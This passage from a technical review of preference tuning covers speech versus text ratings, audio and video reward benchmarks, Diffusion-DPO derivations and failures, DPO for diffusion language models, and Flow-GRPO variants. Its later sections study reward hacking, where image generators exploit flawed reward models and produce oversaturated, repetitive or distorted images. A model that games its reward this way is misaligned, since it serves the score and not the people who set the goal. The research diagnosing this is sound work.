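where $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $R_k$ that of the average of $k$ raters. With about nine raters, reliability reached 0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Speech ratings are therefore no noisier than text ratings, though they took longer to collect (136 seconds per trial compared with 79).

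But the two groups gave the higher average rating to the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Part of this disagreement is probably noise. The reliability figures describe ratings of individual answers, and the difference between two similar answers is harder to measure. On prompts where an AI rater saw little difference between the answers, a single person's rating matched their own group's overall winner only about half the time. A useful control would be to split the readers in half and count how often the two halves agree.

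There is also evidence that hearing the answers has a real effect. A statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it allowed this effect to vary from prompt to prompt. The winner changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others. In their comments, listeners more often mentioned the user and whether the answer helped, while readers more often mentioned detail.

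Listeners also picked a winner on smaller rating gaps, averaging 28 points compared with 42 for readers. A developer who uses a cutoff chosen for text to treat small gaps as ties would therefore throw away real preferences about speech. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for text. Both groups favored whichever answer came second, so developers need to vary the order.

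These results are about text read aloud, and listeners behaved more like readers when the voice was more expressive. The researchers also left out offensive content and anything involving safety or refusals, so it remains unknown whether people judge a spoken refusal differently from a written one.

### How well reward models cover audio and video

Most preference data is about text and images. Align Anything (2024) collected human preferences on a large scale across other modalities as well, but reward models for audio and video remain less developed. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to measure this gap, Omni-RewardBench, with 3,725 pairs of outputs across nine tasks. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and the judge decides which output meets it better or calls a tie.

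Only six of the 30 general-purpose models tested could judge the audio tasks, and none of the five existing specialized reward models could. The table shows accuracy on five of the tasks. Random guessing among the three options would be right about a third of the time.

| Judge | Answers about text | Answers about video | Answers about audio | Generated video | Generated audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
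| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 69.3% | 62.8% | 65.0% | 44.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 74.1% | 60.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 65.7% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.6% |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 75.3% | 68.9% | 70.6% | 64.1% | 64.0% |

The general-purpose models clearly do worst on generated audio, though all of them date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones may do better. Jin and colleagues' own reward model, in the last row, did much better on generated audio even though its training data contained no audio preferences. Its lead is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose its cutoff for ties to maximize accuracy on the benchmark itself.

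The scores for answers about audio and video may also be too high. One sample criterion compares descriptions of a piece of music by their use of technical vocabulary, which a judge can assess without hearing the music. This could help explain why training only on text preferences raised one model's accuracy on answers about audio from 60.5% to 69.8%.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, built a test with fewer clues of this kind. Each of its 2,100 pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer to a question about a video, and both answers are similar in length and include full reasoning. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 62.9% of the time, and most open models scored below 55%. A reward model trained on 35,000 video pairs and a larger set of image pairs reached 63.8%. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports similar difficulty with choosing the best of four answers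 about a video; its best model was right 50.7% of the time.

Wei and colleagues conclude that preferences learned from text and images don't transfer to video, but *MSRL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on text improved reward models for images. Both findings can hold if training on text improves how a reward model weighs an argument but not how it checks that argument against a video. For outputs that combine modalities, developers probably need new human judgments, such as those collected for *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for generated video with sound.

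### Deleting the new modality

An easy way to look for these faults is to delete the image or sound and see whether the score falls. For a reward model, this means rerunning the test with blank images. If accuracy barely changes, either the model doesn't use the images or the test doesn't need them. For speech, replacing the recording with a transcript removes the voice but keeps the words.

However, a fall in the score when the test images are deleted doesn't show that the model learned anything from the images in training. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO on geometry problems with diagrams. Its accuracy rose by 23.8 percentage points, from 17.5%. A copy trained with grey rectangles in place of the diagrams gained 12.5 points when tested with real ones, so about half the gain needed no diagrams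 in training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was nearly four fifths. Yet when tested without diagrams, both 3-billion-parameter models gained less than 4 points over the original model, so deleting the test images would suggest that training had taught them to read diagrams.

Developers therefore also need to do a second training run with the image or sound removed. Ye and colleagues report a good result from this kind of comparison. They wrote questions such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" and paired each with two plots, for which the correct answers often differed. After 30 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 74.0%, while copies trained with grey rectangles in place of the plots gained almost nothing.

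Deletion can also miss a model that uses the wrong modality. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied models that receive an image and a sound together. Asked which instrument is playing, such a model can often answer from the picture. The researchers took pairs of clips with different answers to the same question and tested all four combinations of image and sound. They measured how far swapping the sound changed the model's preference between the two answers ($E_A$), and how far swapping the image did ($E_V$). The image's share of the total effect is

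$$\text{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A|+|E_V|}$$

and should be zero for a question about sound. It was close to one half in both model families they tested, so the image influenced the answers about as much as the sound did. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left it there.

Training on the swapped combinations, with the correct answer always determined by the sound, cut the image's share by 59.9%. When the image and sound pointed to different answers, the model's answer matched the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. Like SymMPO, this method works by making each answer right for one input and wrong for another, so the model has to use the input the question is about.

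## Adapting DPO to models whose output probabilities cannot be computed

DPO needs the probability of each output, which nobody can compute for a diffusion model, so developers use an estimate. Relying on an estimate can cause training to make the preferred outputs worse, and random noise in the estimate can hide the preference. The main alternative to DPO is online reinforcement learning, which scores outputs that the model generates during training.

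### Deriving the loss for image generators

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to image generators in 2024, and many later methods start from their version, Diffusion-DPO. A diffusion model turns pure noise, $y_T$, into a finished image, $y_0$, over $T$ steps. Each single step has a known probability, because the model predicts a bell curve for the slightly cleaner image that comes next. But the probability of the finished image for prompt $x$ is a sum over every path that could have led to it:

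$$\pi_\theta(y_0|x) = \int p(y_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}|y_t,x)\;dy_1\cdots dy_T$$

There are far too many paths to add up. Diffusion-DPO therefore compares whole paths, $y_{0:T}$, instead of finished images:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_{0:T}|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_{0:T}|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_{0:T}|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_{0:T}|x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

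The inner average covers the paths by which the model could have reached the preferred image $y^w_0$ and the rejected image $y^l_0$. The drawback of this change is that the KL penalty now applies to the path as well as the image, so it penalizes reaching the same images by a different path.

The probability of a path is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The model and the reference model start from the same noise, which cancels:

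$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{0:T}|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{0:T}|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}|y_t,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{t-1}|y_t,x)}$$

This step is exact, but the next one is an approximation. Sampling the paths by which the model would have reached a particular image is impractical, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished image and treats the noisy versions as if the model had passed through them. This replaces the model's reverse process with the forward process, and the two match only if the model undoes the noise perfectly. Real models make errors that build up over many steps, so Diffusion-DPO may train a model on noisy images unlike those it encounters when generating.

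In *Inversion-DPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this replacement by running a deterministic version of the generation process backwards from the finished image. They report that training converged more than twice as fast. The paths this recovers are still approximate, because the method assumes that the model predicts almost the same noise at neighboring steps.

The loss at this point still needs every step of the path for each pair, because the sum is inside the function $-\log\sigma$. That function is convex, so Jensen's inequality applies:

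$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[z]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(z)\big]$$

A sum over $T$ steps is $T$ times their average. Diffusion-DPO moves this average outside the loss function, $-\log\sigma(z)$, so that training can estimate the loss from one random step per pair. The new loss is an upper bound on the original, and a good step can no longer offset a bad one. Suppose a path has two steps, with $z$ values of 3 and −1. Their average is 1, which gives an original loss of 0.31. The new loss is the average of 0.05 and 1.31, or 0.68. The gradient is now largest at the step where the model favors the wrong image, even though the model favors the right one overall.

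Some derivations, including those in *Linear-DPO* (2026) and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025), replace the paths first and then apply Jensen's inequality, while Lai and colleagues start with the inequality. Both orders lead to a loss on single steps.

The last step turns probabilities into errors. At each step, the model and the reference model predict bell curves of the same width, so only the centers matter. Comparing the centers amounts to comparing how well each model predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the image. Let

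$$\Delta_t(y) = \|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,x)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t,t,x)\|^2$$

be the model's error on image $y$ at step $t$ minus the reference model's error. The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diff-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[\Delta_t(y^w)-\Delta_t(y^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The loss falls as the model gets better at denoising preferred images compared with rejected ones.

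### How much each step counts

In practice, developers usually treat $\omega_t$ as a constant. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that, with this choice, the implied reward, $-\Delta_t$, was much smaller in the early steps of generation. The model settles the layout in those steps, when the image is mostly noise, and fills in texture later. Preferences about layout may therefore have less influence than preferences about texture.

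Their remedy was to sample the early steps more often, give them more weight, and update the reference model, within limits, during training. They used five automatic scores to compare images from the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with images from the original model. Diffusion-DPO won 69.4% of these comparisons on average, and the full method won 78.8%. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, which by itself raised the rate to 76.8%. Sampling early steps more often, with no other change, lowered the rate to 67.8%. Adding the new weights to the other two changes raised it only slightly, from 77.0% to 78.8%.

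A diffusion loss can still be related to probability after its weights are changed. With the original weights, the sum of denoising errors gives an evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never higher than the true log-probability. *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) shows that the commonly used reweighted losses correspond to better bounds. That result is about learning from data, though, and does not establish which weights are best for learning preferences.

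### When the loss improves and the preferred image gets worse

DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, which mDPO's anchor is meant to prevent. In Diffusion-DPO, the loss can likewise fall while both errors rise. Suppose the model starts as a copy of the reference model, with an error of 0.10 on both images, and the scale factor $\beta T\omega_t$ is 40. The table compares two possible results of training.

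| | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Both errors rise | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Preferred error falls | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the difference is $0.01 - 0.06 = -0.05$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(40 \times 0.05) = -\log\sigma(2) \approx 0.13$. The third row has the same difference and therefore the same loss, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell the two cases apart.

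*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 2,000 training steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap between the errors widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. With longer training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts.

*Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more severe case in a 14-billion-parameter video model. The loss dropped quickly while both errors rose sharply, and the videos eventually collapsed into a grid-like blur. The damage builds up over training, so DPO can still help if training stops early enough. In another experiment in the paper, raters preferred the videos of a model trained with plain DPO to the original model's in 278 cases, preferred the original's in 141, and called 75 equal.

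Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, explain why the preferred output can suffer. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make the preferred and rejected outputs more probable. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log-probability of the preferred output by an amount proportional to

$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

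If the two outputs are nearly identical, $g_w$ and $g_l$ point in almost the same direction. The rejected output usually has the larger error, which makes $g_l$ longer. If $g_w$ has length 1 and $g_l$ has length 3 in the same direction, the change is $1 - 3 = -2$, and the preferred output becomes less probable. Closely matched pairs are useful because they isolate a single fault, but they are also the most prone to this problem.

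In *DenseDPO* (2025), blurring one region of an image raised the model's error even in regions without blur. Since DPO raises the error on the rejected image, it would also train the model to do worse on regions with nothing wrong.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers in text models, even on test data. The denoising error in a diffusion model directly affects the picture, which may be why the damage is so visible.

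### Reducing the weight of the rejected output

Three proposed safeguards all make the rejected output count for less than the preferred one during training. If training multiplies $g_l$ by a factor $\lambda$, a small step leaves the preferred output no worse as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive. In the example with lengths of 1 and 3, $\lambda$ can be at most one third.

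Fu and colleagues compute such a limit at every training step. Using the full gradients would have raised the time per step from 183 to 314 seconds, so they use gradients with respect to the model's output, which training computes anyway. To allow for the inaccuracy, they multiply the limit by $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. This shortcut took 184 seconds per step and scored about as well as the full calculation, but it has no strict guarantee, and even the exact limit holds only for small steps. They suggest raising $\mu$ if the preferred error drifts upwards, and lowering it if the gap between the errors stops growing while the preferred error is stable.

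With this safeguard, Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 66.8% to 77.3% on five automatic scores. But much of that gain may come from largely ignoring the rejected images. The researchers set $\mu$ to 0.9, which gives the rejected images little influence, and their supervised fine-tuning baseline scored about as well. Kang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on the preferred images alone won 76.8% of comparisons, well ahead of Diffusion-DPO.

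The results for SDXL, a stronger image generator, are better evidence for using rejected images. Supervised fine-tuning lowered all five scores, while safeguarded DPO raised them all slightly. The training images may have been no better than what SDXL could already produce, in which case imitating them would not help.

Du and colleagues add an ordinary denoising loss on the preferred video:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + r\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y^w_t,t,x)\|^2$$

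They set $r$ equal to the weight that DPO currently gives the preferred error, so the preferred video counts twice as much as the rejected one. This is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of one half. Training became stable, and raters preferred the results to plain DPO's by 262 to 129, with 104 ties. On a benchmark measure of how often videos contain substantial motion, fine-tuning on the real videos alone lowered the score from 52.1% to 46.9%, whereas the combined loss raised it to 54.3%.

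Liu and colleagues add a penalty, $\lambda'\max(0,\Delta_t(y^w))$, to the difference between the errors. It applies only when the model does worse than the reference model on the preferred video. In the example with errors of 0.11 and 0.16, $\lambda'$ would have to be 5 to cancel the whole improvement in the loss. With the penalty, the model's error on preferred videos stayed close to the reference model's or below it, while without the penalty it rose late in training. The penalty's effect on the videos is less certain, because the quality comparisons test how the pairs are built and the frames chosen, not the penalty.

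### Using the tuned model as guidance

Another approach is to leave the original model unchanged and use the tuned one to steer it. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, borrow the idea from the usual way of making an image follow its prompt, which exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt. At each step, they combine the two models' noise predictions:

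$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}}-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A guidance weight $w$ of 1 gives the tuned model, and a higher weight exaggerates what the model learned from tuning. DPO training can therefore stop after a few iterations, before it does much damage, and a higher $w$ can make up for the short training. Users can also adjust $w$ without retraining.

A second version drops the DPO loss and fine-tunes one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected images. It then adds $w(\epsilon_+-\epsilon_-)$ to the original model's prediction, where $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the two copies' predictions. Neither copy trains to increase an error, so training can't cause the failure described above, but a large $w$ could still distort the images.

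Jiang and colleagues report that both versions beat Diffusion-DPO on preference scores and image diversity, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. However, generation takes more computation, since each step requires predictions from two models in the first version and three in the second.

### DPO for diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with masked tokens instead of random noise. In training, it sees an answer $y$ with some tokens hidden and learns to fill them in. It has no exact probability for the whole answer either, but it does have an ELBO:

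$$B_\pi(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log\pi(y_i|x,y_t)\Big] \le \log\pi(y|x)$$

Here $t$ is a random masking rate between 0 and 1, and $y_t$ is the answer with about that share of its tokens hidden. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put these bounds into the DPO loss in place of log-probabilities. The score inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$s = \beta\big[B_{\pi_\theta}(y_w|x)-B_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y_w|x)\big]-\beta\big[B_{\pi_\theta}(y_l|x)-B_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y_l|x)\big]$$

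A difference between lower bounds is not a bound, so this works only if the gaps between the bounds and the true values are small or cancel out. Zhu and colleagues argue that the gaps are negligible for a well-trained model.

They focus on a different source of error. Averaging over every masking rate and every mask is infeasible, so training uses a few random samples to get a noisy estimate of the score, $\hat s$. Even if $\hat s$ is right on average, the loss computed from it is too high on average, again because of Jensen's inequality. For example, suppose the true score is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69, and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The loss is then either 0.13 or 2.13, which averages to 1.13. Diffusion-DPO samples one step per pair and allows the same error by minimizing an upper bound on the loss.

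Zhu and colleagues proved that the variance of $\hat s$ limits both the bias this adds to the loss and the extra variance:

$$\text{bias} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big], \qquad V_{\text{est}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big]$$

They reduce the variance of $\hat s$ in three ways:

- They take more samples for each ELBO, eight by default.
- They use a different masking rate for every sample, because several masks at the same rate provide less new information.
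- They give the model and the reference model the same masked answers, so that much of the noise cancels when they subtract one bound from the other.

The table shows how these choices affected LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 350,000 preference pairs. GSM8K tests mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard tests answers to difficult user requests.

| Masking rates × masks per rate | Same masks for both models | Variance of $\hat s$ | Gradient variance from sampling | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
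|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |

The last row is the finished model, LLaDA 1.5. It improved on all nine benchmarks, including a rise from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, although the gains on two others were under half a point. Extra samples account for 3.2 points of the 4.7-point gain on GSM8K, but only 0.8 of the 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. They also increased the computation for this stage of training about eightfold. That was still less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining, but the experiment does not show whether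 using the same amount on more preference pairs would have worked as well.

In the row with different masks for the two models, the variance of $\hat s$ was about 1,000 times higher than with the same masks, yet GSM8K fell by less than a point and Arena-Hard had its best result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. Another possible reason is that the gradient's variance rose only about fourfold, because noise from the reference model affects the gradient through a factor between 0 and 1. Gradient variance is therefore probably a better quantity to monitor than the variance of $\hat s$.

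Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, used DPO on much larger diffusion language models, the largest with 100 billion parameters. They took a single random sample for each ELBO estimate, but they had 1.5 million preference pairs, over four times as many as LLaDA 1.5. This may be a sensible trade. Zhu and colleagues showed that, for a batch of $m$ pairs,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{loss}) = \frac{1}{m}\big(V_{\text{data}}+V_{\text{est}}\big)$$

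where $V_{\text{data}}$ comes from differences between pairs and $V_{\text{est}}$ from random sampling. More samples per pair reduce only $V_{\text{est}}$, while more pairs reduce the effect of both. If good pairs are plentiful, one sample from each of eight pairs should therefore give a steadier loss than eight samples from one pair. But more pairs don't reduce the bias.

The larger model averaged 73.2 across 47 benchmarks, close to the 73.6 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an autoregressive model. The LLaDA score is for the finished model, so we can't tell from it how much DPO contributed or whether more samples would have helped. None of the benchmarks for either LLaDA model tests refusals, which raise separate problems in diffusion language models.

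### Telling a noisy estimate from bad preference data

If a tuned model fails to favor the better outputs, the cause could be noisy estimates or bad preference pairs. A developer can measure the noise by freezing the model and scoring the same pair many times, with new random steps or masks each time. If a pair's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, a single estimate will favor the wrong output about 40% of the time, while an average of 16 estimates will do so about 16% of the time. If the average clearly favors the output that the label rejects even after many estimates, more sampling won't help. Either the label is wrong or the model hasn't learned the preference, and asking people to judge a sample of such pairs again would help show which.

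This check would help explain a result from Kang and colleagues, who tested how often the implied reward was higher for the preferred image in 5,000 pairs from outside the training set. A published Diffusion-DPO model was right 48.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Random sampling pulls this accuracy towards 50%, so the model may have learned more than the test could detect. But Kang and colleagues' own model scored 60.1% on the same test, so sampling noise is unlikely to fully explain the result.

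Training runs can separate the two causes more directly. LLaDA 1.5's ablations changed the sampling but kept the same pairs, so the improvement on GSM8K points to noise as the cause. Du and colleagues instead varied the pairs, training the same video model with DPO on two sets of 4,932. In one set, annotators had chosen between two generated videos. In the other, each pair had one real video and one generated video. Only 10.9% of the annotators' pairs had both a clear difference and a good preferred video.

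Raters favored the model trained with real videos by 217 to 95, with 183 ties. They also favored it, by 240 to 142, over a model trained on both sets of pairs, which had twice as much data. The loss was estimated the same way throughout, so the difference must have come mainly from the pairs.

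## Reinforcement learning on image, video and audio generators

Online reinforcement learning doesn't need a fixed set of preference pairs. It also avoids one of the approximations in Diffusion-DPO, because the model generates each image during training and developers can use the real path from noise to image instead of estimating it. But GRPO needs varied outputs for each prompt and a probability for every step, and a flow model's usual way of generating images doesn't provide the step probabilities.

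### Making the sampler random

Flow models normally generate images deterministically, so the starting noise fixes everything that follows. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, made the process random. Let $y_t$ be a partly noisy image, with $t$ running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). An ordinary step of length $h$ follows the model's velocity $v_\theta$:

$$y_{t-h} = y_t - h\,v_\theta(y_t,t,x)$$

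Flow-GRPO replaces it with

$$y_{t-h} = y_t - h\Big[v_\theta(y_t,t,x) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat n\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\hat n = y_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the image, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much fresh noise to add. Each step removes a little more of the estimated noise than usual and replaces it with fresh noise. If the steps are very small, these two changes balance, and the images at each stage have the same distribution as they would without them.

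The next image now follows a bell curve with a known center, $\mu_\theta$, and a known width, $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$. GRPO can therefore use a ratio of step probabilities where it used a ratio of token probabilities for text:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t-h}\,|\,y_t,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{t-h}\,|\,y_t,x)}$$

The KL penalty for a step also has an exact formula, $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2h)$.

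In practice the denoising steps are not small. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per image in training and 40 in testing, which made training over four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Too little added noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that traces some reward hacking to noise left in the images, which reward models can score as if it were fine texture.

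Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks that software can check. In one, the image had to contain the right objects in the right number, color and position. If the prompt asked for four giraffes and the image showed three, the counting reward was 0.75. In the other task, the image had to contain a given piece of text. The table shows the results with and without the KL penalty, along with two scores for general quality on unrelated prompts.

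| Training | Task accuracy | Image quality (DeQA) | Predicted preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: before training | 63% | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects: no KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects: KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text: before training | 59% | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Text: no KL penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text: KL penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |

The penalty prevented most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy, although training took longer. Training on prompts with two to four objects also raised the model's accuracy on prompts with five or six, from 13% to 48%.

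The researchers also trained the model on PickScore, a reward model fitted to human preferences. Without the penalty, image quality didn't decline, but the model produced nearly identical pictures from different starting noise. PickScore rates one image at a time, so it can't detect a loss of variety. Developers need to compare several images for the same prompt to notice the loss.

Later methods avoid the random steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, use no step probabilities and weight the ordinary training loss on each generated output by its reward. Low-scoring outputs get negative weights, which raise the model's error on them, much as DPO does with rejected images. Choi, Guo and colleagues estimate that their method takes 5.8 GPU-hours per round of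 training on a small video model, compared with 13.5 for Flow-GRPO.

### One score for every step

Flow-GRPO assigns the finished image's advantage to every sampling step, regardless of how much each step contributed. GRPO on text has the same problem, since it assigns the whole response's advantage to every token. But individual steps are easy to judge in a flow model, because its deterministic sampler can finish the image from any point along the path.

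Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, do this at every step and score the results. If $R_t$ is the score of the image finished from $y_t$, the reward for the next step is the gain

$$\Delta R_t = R_{t-h} - R_t$$

Suppose the scores along a path are 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The three steps earn +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2, and GRPO then compares each gain with the gains of other images at the same step. Flow-GRPO would instead credit all three steps with the final 0.8, including the second, which lowered the score.

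These gains also exposed a problem with the added noise. At the usual noise level, every image Deng and colleagues sampled got worse at one of the late steps. GRPO only compares images with one another, so it would reinforce whichever one the noise degraded least. Their method sets a separate noise level for each step so that gains and losses roughly balance.

DenseGRPO raised accuracy from 95% to 97% on the object task and from 92% to 95% on the text task. PickScore was 21.72 for the original model, 23.31 with Flow-GRPO and 24.64 with DenseGRPO. However, the DeQA quality score fell from 4.01 to 3.83 on the object task and from 4.22 to 4.06 on the PickScore task, which Deng and colleagues call slight reward hacking. More precise credit helps the model raise its reward even when the reward is flawed.

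The extra scoring also takes a lot of compute. Twenty training steps took 19 GPU-hours when the sampler finished each image properly and 11 when it jumped to the end in a single step. The single-step version performed worse than ordinary Flow-GRPO, probably because reward models are unreliable on badly finished images.

### Clipping that stops restraining updates

For a high-scoring output, GRPO's clipping takes effect only when the probability ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that this never happened in its Flow-GRPO runs, so training could reinforce high-scoring images without restraint from clipping. Ratios often fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step.

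The formula for a bell curve shows why. Let $d = \mu_{\mathrm{old}} - \mu_\theta$ be how far training has moved the center of a step. Then

$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\|d\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h} - \frac{d\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt h}$$

The second term is random and averages to zero, but the first is always negative. With $m = \|d\|/(\sigma_t\sqrt h)$, the log-ratio has mean $-m^2/2$ and standard deviation $m$. If $m$ is 0.2, the ratio is below 1 about 54% of the time. If $m$ is 4, it is below 1 about 98% of the time, and few good images can reach the upper limit.

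Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to the use of bell curves in place of token probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the new model from the old one, so it is negative for chat models too. The two cases probably differ in the size of the shift. Each step in an image generator changes thousands of numbers at once, so many small changes can add up to a large $m$.

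Their repair removes the negative term and rescales the rest:

$$\log\hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\sqrt h\,\Big(\log\rho_t + \frac{\|d\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}\Big) = -\,d\cdot\epsilon$$

The result is centered and has a similar spread at every step, so a single pair of limits can work, though it is no longer a true probability ratio. The method also reweights the steps, which reduced the variation in gradient size between them from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold.

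The table compares standard training with GRPO-Guard. Quality is the average of three other reward models' scores, scaled so that the original model scores 1. The FLUX.1-dev runs used DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO.

| Model and task | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, GRPO-Guard | Quality, standard | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, objects | 94% | 95% | 0.84 | 0.89 |
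| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 94% | 93% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, objects | 80% | 81% | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 90% | 89% | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Quality was higher in every case at about the same accuracy, though Stable Diffusion still lost 11% on the object task. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so they don't show whether GRPO-Guard works better than one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct a flawed reward model.

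### Rewards that overlook distorted objects

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied the reward models themselves. They trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts which images people will prefer.
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there.
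- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPS and GDino together.

Training on a reward mostly raised that reward and closely related measures, while other measures fell. With GDino or ORM, the model got better at including the requested objects, but its scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality dropped. With HPS, preference and aesthetic scores rose, but the images matched their prompts less well. After about 1,200 steps, the scores in the HPS run began to collapse. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains.

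The images showed the same biases. HPS led to oversaturated colors, while GDino and ORM led to simple scenes centered on one or two objects. Distorted objects appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why training didn't remove these faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. In each pair, both images had the same prompt, but only one contained distortions. They then checked which image each reward model scored higher.

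| Reward model | Undistorted image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
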